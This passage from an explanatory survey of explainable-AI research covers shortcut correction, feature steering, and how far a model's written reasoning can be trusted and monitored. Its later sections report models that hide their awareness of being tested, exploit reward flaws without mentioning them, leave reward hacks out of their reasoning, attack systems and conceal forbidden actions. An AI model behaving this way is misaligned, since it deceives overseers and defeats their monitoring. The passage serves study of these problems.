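To test this, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to one corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Their network scored 96 percent on ordinary test digits and 55 percent on those with the misleading squares. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) later compared several corrections on digits, on pictures of clothing with similar squares, and on photographs of skin lesions. The table shows test accuracy.

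| Correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on gradients (Ross and colleagues' method) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on GradCAM heatmaps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Reward for using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Added counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| No squares in the data | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

On the first two datasets, the gradient penalty completely undid the damage. Rewarding the network for using the right region did not help on the clothing pictures, presumably because a network can use the shirt and still use the square as well.

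Counterexamples are extra training pictures that break the link between the square and the answer. They worked as well as the penalty on digits and almost as well on clothing, so an engineer who already knows about the squares could change the data instead. Ross and colleagues point out that changing the data requires rules suited to each domain, while their penalty needs only the marks. But people can mark only what they can locate, so a hip X-ray model that relies on the type of scanner would be hard to correct this way, because the scanner affects the whole image.

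No correction improved accuracy on the skin lesions. The test photographs may contain the same misleading cues, in which case ignoring them would not raise accuracy. The explanations did change, however. Friedrich and colleagues scored how much each explanation focused on the marked regions. The penalty halved this score for gradients, from 33.2 to 16.6 percent, but lowered it only from 63.6 to 58.9 percent for LIME.

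The two methods also disagreed about the digits. After the penalty, the gradient score was zero, while LIME's was still 32.1 percent. The network was as accurate as one that had never seen a square, which suggests that LIME was mostly wrong. For the skin lesions, accuracy can't show whether the network stopped using the cue or training only changed the gradients that it penalised.

Marking examples also takes work. On a set of tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5 percent of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. They reduced this to 50 by including marked examples in every training batch.

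Their second method needs no marks. It trains a network, finds the inputs with the largest gradients, then trains another network with a penalty on those gradients, so that an expert can choose between models that work for different reasons. The coloured images followed two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row, and an ordinary network always learned the corner rule. The second network learned the other rule, and a third, with both rules penalised, did no better than guessing. The procedure depends on the explanation to determine what to penalise next. But real data may allow far more than two rules, and an expert would have to recognise the good one.

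A penalty can only make a model ignore a feature. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk, because hospitals had given them better care. Penalising the model's use of asthma would make it ignore the condition, when it should treat asthma as raising the risk. Ordinary test data wouldn't expose the mistake, since the asthma patients in it would have had the same extra care. An explanation could reveal it, but fixing it would take data or medical knowledge about how these patients fare without that care.

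### Correcting a concept instead of a pixel

Doctors think more in terms of bone spurs and narrowed joints than pixels. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts like these and then calculates its output from them alone. Bhatt and colleagues described a system with a similar structure that detects drowsy drivers by combining signs such as closed eyes and yawns.

Suppose a model grades arthritis by adding the score for bone spurs to twice the score for joint narrowing, with each score between 0 and 1. It estimates 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing from an X-ray, which gives a grade of 1.3. A radiologist who can see that the joint is clearly narrowed changes the 0.2 to 1, and the grade rises to 2.9. The correction necessarily changes the grade because the grade is calculated from these scores, whereas editing a heatmap would not change it.

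The network that estimates the concepts is still a black box, and its score for narrowing could depend on a hospital tag. It may also learn to pass on extra information through the scores, which is called leakage. If it gives 0.20 for X-rays from one hospital and 0.25 for those from another, a flexible final stage can learn to tell the hospitals apart. When the radiologist replaces the score with 1, that hidden signal disappears and the output may get worse, even though the correction was right. Leakage is most likely when the list of concepts leaves out something useful, but a longer list requires experts to label more concepts in the training data.

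Correcting a concept in this way also fixes only the case at hand and does not change the model. The radiologist could have changed the grade directly, so the concepts are worth having only if correcting them is faster or more accurate. They probably help most when there are dozens of concepts and the expert disagrees with only one.

### Guided Zoom and driving systems that take advice

DARPA's programme produced Guided Zoom, which corrects an image classifier's errors without human involvement by checking the classifier's evidence against its training. It removed between 11 and 15 percent of the errors on images of birds, dogs and aircraft. According to Turek, it is particularly effective for classes that look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft.

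Algorithms first developed for explanation made this improvement in performance possible. But the reported comparison is with a conventional network, so it doesn't show whether another way of rechecking the image would have done as well. The method also gives users no new control, since the software makes the correction itself.

In another DARPA project, at UC Berkeley, people gave a self-driving system advice as written rules. Turek describes such systems as the counterpart of explainable ones, because they take in explanations and change their behaviour. The advice improved safety and supplied knowledge about the world missing from the system's training. It also raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did, although Turek gives no figures.

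The reported gain in safety matters more than the gain in trust, because greater trust is welcome only if the system is trustworthy. The safety gain came from people explaining things to the machine, rather than the other way around. Someone can tell a car to slow down near a school without knowing how its network works. An explanation from the car might help them notice which rule is missing, but they might also notice by watching it drive past a few schools.

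### Steering a language model through its features

Users guide large language models with prompts. Researchers have also tried to control these models by finding the part of a model's internal activity that represents a concept and strengthening or weakening it.

Single neurons are awkward for this because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual theory, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads them across overlapping groups of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, define it as

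$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal activity at one word, and *z* is a much longer list of features. The function σ sets every feature below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

which is the error in rebuilding *x* plus a penalty on the number of active features. Each word therefore activates only a few features, and many of these seem to match a recognisable topic, such as baseball. Another language model usually writes the labels.

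To steer with feature *f*, researchers fix its value at some number α, rebuild the activity, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+(\alpha-z_f)\,w_f$$

where *w*ᶠ is the row of *W*ᵈᵉᶜ that belongs to the feature. If the baseball feature stands at 5 and a researcher sets it to 100, the software adds 95 times the baseball direction. The model then carries on as usual and, if all goes well, brings baseball into its reply.

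Simpler methods can also find a direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for doing this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for each of the two layers tested in each model. A language model gave every reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. A separate test measured how well each method detected a concept in a text.

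| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

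Prompting, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, was best by a wide margin, and its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one. Difference in means, which takes the average activity for texts that include a concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't, beat the autoencoder on both tests. Even counting words, with an AUC of 0.914, detected concepts better than the autoencoder's labelled features.

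Choosing the autoencoder's feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, detected concepts almost perfectly but was among the worst methods for steering. Suppressor variables may be part of the reason. In Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example, the best detector of disease adds blood pressure and subtracts age, so moving a patient's data in that direction would raise their blood pressure and lower their age. The difference in means between sick and healthy patients involves only blood pressure, so steering along it would leave age unchanged.

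Prompts have weaknesses that AxBench doesn't measure. For example, users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who successfully used autoencoders to stop models from writing regular expressions (search patterns) in code. No competing method gave better control without doing more damage to the models' other abilities.

### How much depends on the labels

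Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly caused the autoencoders' low scores. The automatic labels they used often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tested better labels, based on the topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each feature to the tag that its activity best predicted, kept up to 50 matches per forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

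With these labels, steering on several forums came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but still trailed prompting. The gap with prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. This is good evidence that many features influence what their labels describe.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is weaker evidence of practical control. Prompting also did better with the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have too, but they compared their results with LoRA's old score. They also started from the features and kept those with the best matches, whereas a company usually starts with the behaviour it wants to change, and a suitable feature may not exist. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it more useful for research than for products. Researchers can use it to check labels, because if turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model talk about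 baseball, the label is probably right.

Better ways of choosing features may improve steering. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether autoencoders are necessary. It attributes the confusing neurons in a well-known older image network to design problems rather than superposition. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and reports understanding most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If that holds up, researchers could do without autoencoders, but the AxBench results suggest that being able to interpret a neuron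 doesn't guarantee being able to steer with it.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Some of the largest interpretability teams have changed their approach. Google DeepMind's team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, then announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The post recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

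Simple methods sometimes fail. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Telling the model that the situation is real would probably not reassure it, and might make it more suspicious. Changing its internal activity is a more promising way to find out how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

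Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult, and now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Another reason is that investigators need to find out why AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

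Putting a language model's internal activity into words has proved easier than explaining it fully. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for doing this. One copy of the language model turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. The description must therefore carry information about the activity, but training does not directly reward it for being true or easy to understand.

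Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents with the comparison methods, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data.

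These are the best cases so far for needing an explanation, because tests of a model's outputs can't show what the model left out. But a simpler tool may be enough when a company knows what it is looking for. AxBench found that a linear probe can detect a known concept very well, and engineers can check its scores against labelled examples. Written descriptions are more useful for problems that nobody thought to look for, but their accuracy is harder to check.

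Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for describing a model's internal activity in words. A monitor can alert staff to a problem, but someone still has to stop the model or retrain it. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also says that retraining often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character, for example, frequently change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

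## Explanations written by language models

Few people will ever inspect a model's internal activity, but anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer and get a fluent paragraph in seconds. Most explanations used to reach only engineers, and chatbots make it easier to get them to other people. Someone whose application was refused can ask for reasons in plain words, then ask what a term means or what to do next, without the company having to design a chart for every question.

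A chatbot generates an explanation of its own answer in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. SHAP software, by contrast, follows a fixed procedure, so researchers can work out in advance how its scores might mislead.

### Reasoning, justification and translation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces each piece of text based on everything it has written so far, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 by writing 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then adds them to get 4,042. If a researcher changes the 282 to 292 and the model now answers 4,052, it was using the written reasoning. If it still answers 4,042, either it corrected the error or its answer didn't depend on that line.

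A justification that the user asks for afterwards can't have affected the answer. In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path through the network and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is correct but isn't what the network did.

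Users can test a justification by changing the fact it cites. If a chatbot recommends refusing a loan because of a two-year credit history, they can change the two years to ten and ask again in a new conversation. If the chatbot still recommends refusal, the refusal did not depend on the short history. The short history could still have been a real reason if another fact, such as a low income, was enough for refusal on its own. A proper test would therefore change each fact separately and then both together, which few applicants will do.

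Companies also use language models to put another model's explanation into words, as some banks now do with SHAP values. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that the text can misrepresent the original explanation, which may itself misrepresent the model. Even a perfectly accurate text repeats the original explanation's problems, such as the misleading score for age in Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example.

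### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers usually test whether written reasoning is faithful by introducing a known influence on the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would mention it. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25 percent. A careful study has to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint.

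Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was (A). In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers that almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

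Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before answering, which might have made the text more faithful. Anthropic tested this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned them 39 percent of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw nearly every time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time.

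A low rate doesn't mean the rest of the reasoning is false, but someone who reads three paragraphs arguing for option C would want to know that the model chose C because of the professor's note.

Newer tests often give a model's reasoning to a second model, called a monitor, and measure how well the monitor can predict the first model's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six such tests on 12 models, and the monitor never sees the final answer. Some plant an influence, such as a hint on a science question, stored information about the user that could change the advice, or a suggestion that favours a wrong moral judgment. In another, the monitor has to identify which theorems a model applied. Reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful to do well on these tests, because a monitor may be able to infer from indirect signs that a hint played a part. A member of the public reading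 the same reasoning might miss those signs.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Hint tests may understate how much written reasoning reveals, because a model can copy a hint in a single step without writing about it. Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions, but a hint makes even a hard question easy. On a task with many dependent steps, a model that can't keep the intermediate results in its internal activity has to write them down, so a reader can follow at least part of what it is doing.

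OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that the method will miss some misbehaviour but recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

The argument has limits even for hard tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from the steps it took to reach it. A model may have to write out the arithmetic behind a recommended loan size, but not that it recommended a smaller loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood, so an auditor could check all the arithmetic and still miss the discrimination.

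The argument also offers little to most end users. Deciding on a loan from a short list of inputs is more like following a hint than working through a long proof, and a capable model can probably do it without writing out any reasoning. So the written reasoning may be least reliable for the ordinary decisions that people most often want explained.

### Models that need less written reasoning

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The study examined two indirect signs that a model will be hard to monitor: how well it solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning shows when asked to (controllability). Models that predicted text better after their initial training were also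 better at reasoning without writing, and some design changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, could increase controllability, as could training on text from other models.

This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 report that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse at it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* also found that, across its 12 models, the relationship between control and monitoring depended on which kind of control and which monitoring test the researchers chose, so a model that can avoid certain words on request won't necessarily hide a hint.

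Other evidence is consistent with OpenAI's November study. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) describes safety researchers' complaint that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) calls on every leading company to publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as they get better at predicting text.

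Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that the reasoning left out rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the share stayed about the same. A company that rewards reasoning for how it looks may therefore train the model to omit unflattering details.

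Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, usually defined as

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)$$

where *C* is the reasoning, *Y* is the output and *H* measures uncertainty. If a reader thinks approval and refusal equally likely before reading the reasoning and is certain afterwards, the reasoning has supplied one bit of information. The method doesn't need a monitor during training, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and in ordinary models it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

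This is promising for monitoring but doesn't solve the applicant's problem, because the formula can give a high score to a false reason that matches the output. If a model picks option C because of a hint and then invents an argument for C, the argument still predicts the model's answer perfectly.

### Explanations for people who trust too little or too much

Even a true explanation can lead people to rely on a system inappropriately. In the experiments by Marusich and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, written explanations made people follow an AI more often or depend on it more, including when it was wrong. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested whether the effect depends on how much people already trust the AI.

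Each participant worked through 30 problems. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's advice and its confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

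GPT-4o wrote short explanations supporting each possible answer. When participants saw these only after rating their trust in the AI at 4 or below, they rejected its correct advice less often, and their decisions in those low-trust cases became 10 to 19 percent more accurate. Showing the explanations every time worked less well and made the participating doctors' decisions worse.

Among people whose trust was above 8, counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance. Part of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from making people stop and think, as with Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs.

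The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and gave 60 people the science questions. The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the model's.

| Measure | Trust level | No explanation | Explanation chosen by trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | Below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | Above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
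| Correct final decisions | Below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These effects are large, but a real product would struggle to reproduce them. Its users would have to report their trust after every decision, because the researchers' best estimate of trust from people's behaviour correlated only about 0.5 with the trust they reported. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which loan officers rarely do.

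The method could also serve a company's interests more than its users'. A company that wants people to adopt its product has reason to show supporting explanations to doubters, and less reason to show counter-explanations to enthusiasts. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using models of trust to manipulate people, and suggest telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust.

### Feeling that one understands

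Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven XAI charts, including SHAP plots, a LIME explanation and a heatmap of a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order. On five-point scales, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the written explanation, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used XAI tools gained the most.

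Truss and colleagues did not test how well participants understood the charts. They acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand the charts or only given them an illusion of understanding. Their statistical analysis links almost all of the rise in trust to the rise in perceived understanding, but an illusion of understanding would produce the same link.

The instructions to the language model also make the rise in trust hard to interpret. They required it to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text for the circuit board therefore included the gain in inspectors' accuracy from Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment. Someone could reasonably trust the prediction more after reading that without understanding the heatmap any better. Perceived understanding also rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points, although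 the text included a warning that the heatmap didn't show why the anomaly had occurred.

The experiment also didn't compare good models with faulty ones. To test whether the text improves appropriate trust, researchers would have to include some charts from a model with a known fault and check whether trust in that model falls.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tested understanding and found that people often draw conclusions an explanation doesn't support. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score and answered four questions about each, some of which could not be answered from the explanation.

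Participants usually read the information in an explanation correctly. When it lacked the information they wanted, they rarely noticed, and instead relied on a guess about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine thought a negative SHAP score showed which way to change the input, the mistake that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about with their theorem. Seven assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. All nine judged importance from curves that show only how the score would change if one input varied.

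Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help, even though the correct answers were on the screen. People tended to stick with their favourite explanation and treat the others as confirmation. An ordinary chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people what was wrong with their first conclusion.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides one that can. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary XAI software calculates the numbers, so the language model doesn't have to invent them.

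In an online experiment, 316 people saw either SHAP scores or the curves. One group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. A second group also used a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full chatbot, which also provided a suitable explanation. Everyone then answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. When the explanation did not contain the answer, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

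| Questions | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, not answerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, not answerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full chatbot scored higher even on the four answerable questions. Choosing "cannot tell" more often, which was the right response to the other six, would have lowered their scores on those four, so that habit alone doesn't explain the gain. Extra time may explain some of it, because people with the full chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those without a chatbot.

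The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanations to understand, so a survey alone would have missed the improvement, as in Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment. Truss and colleagues found higher ratings but have no test scores to compare with them.

In the chatbot's records, a language model classified 77.5 percent of people's questions as going beyond what the single explanation in front of them could answer. When that explanation was a set of SHAP scores, the most common such question was what the applicant could change. The full chatbot can answer that with a counterfactual from the credit model.
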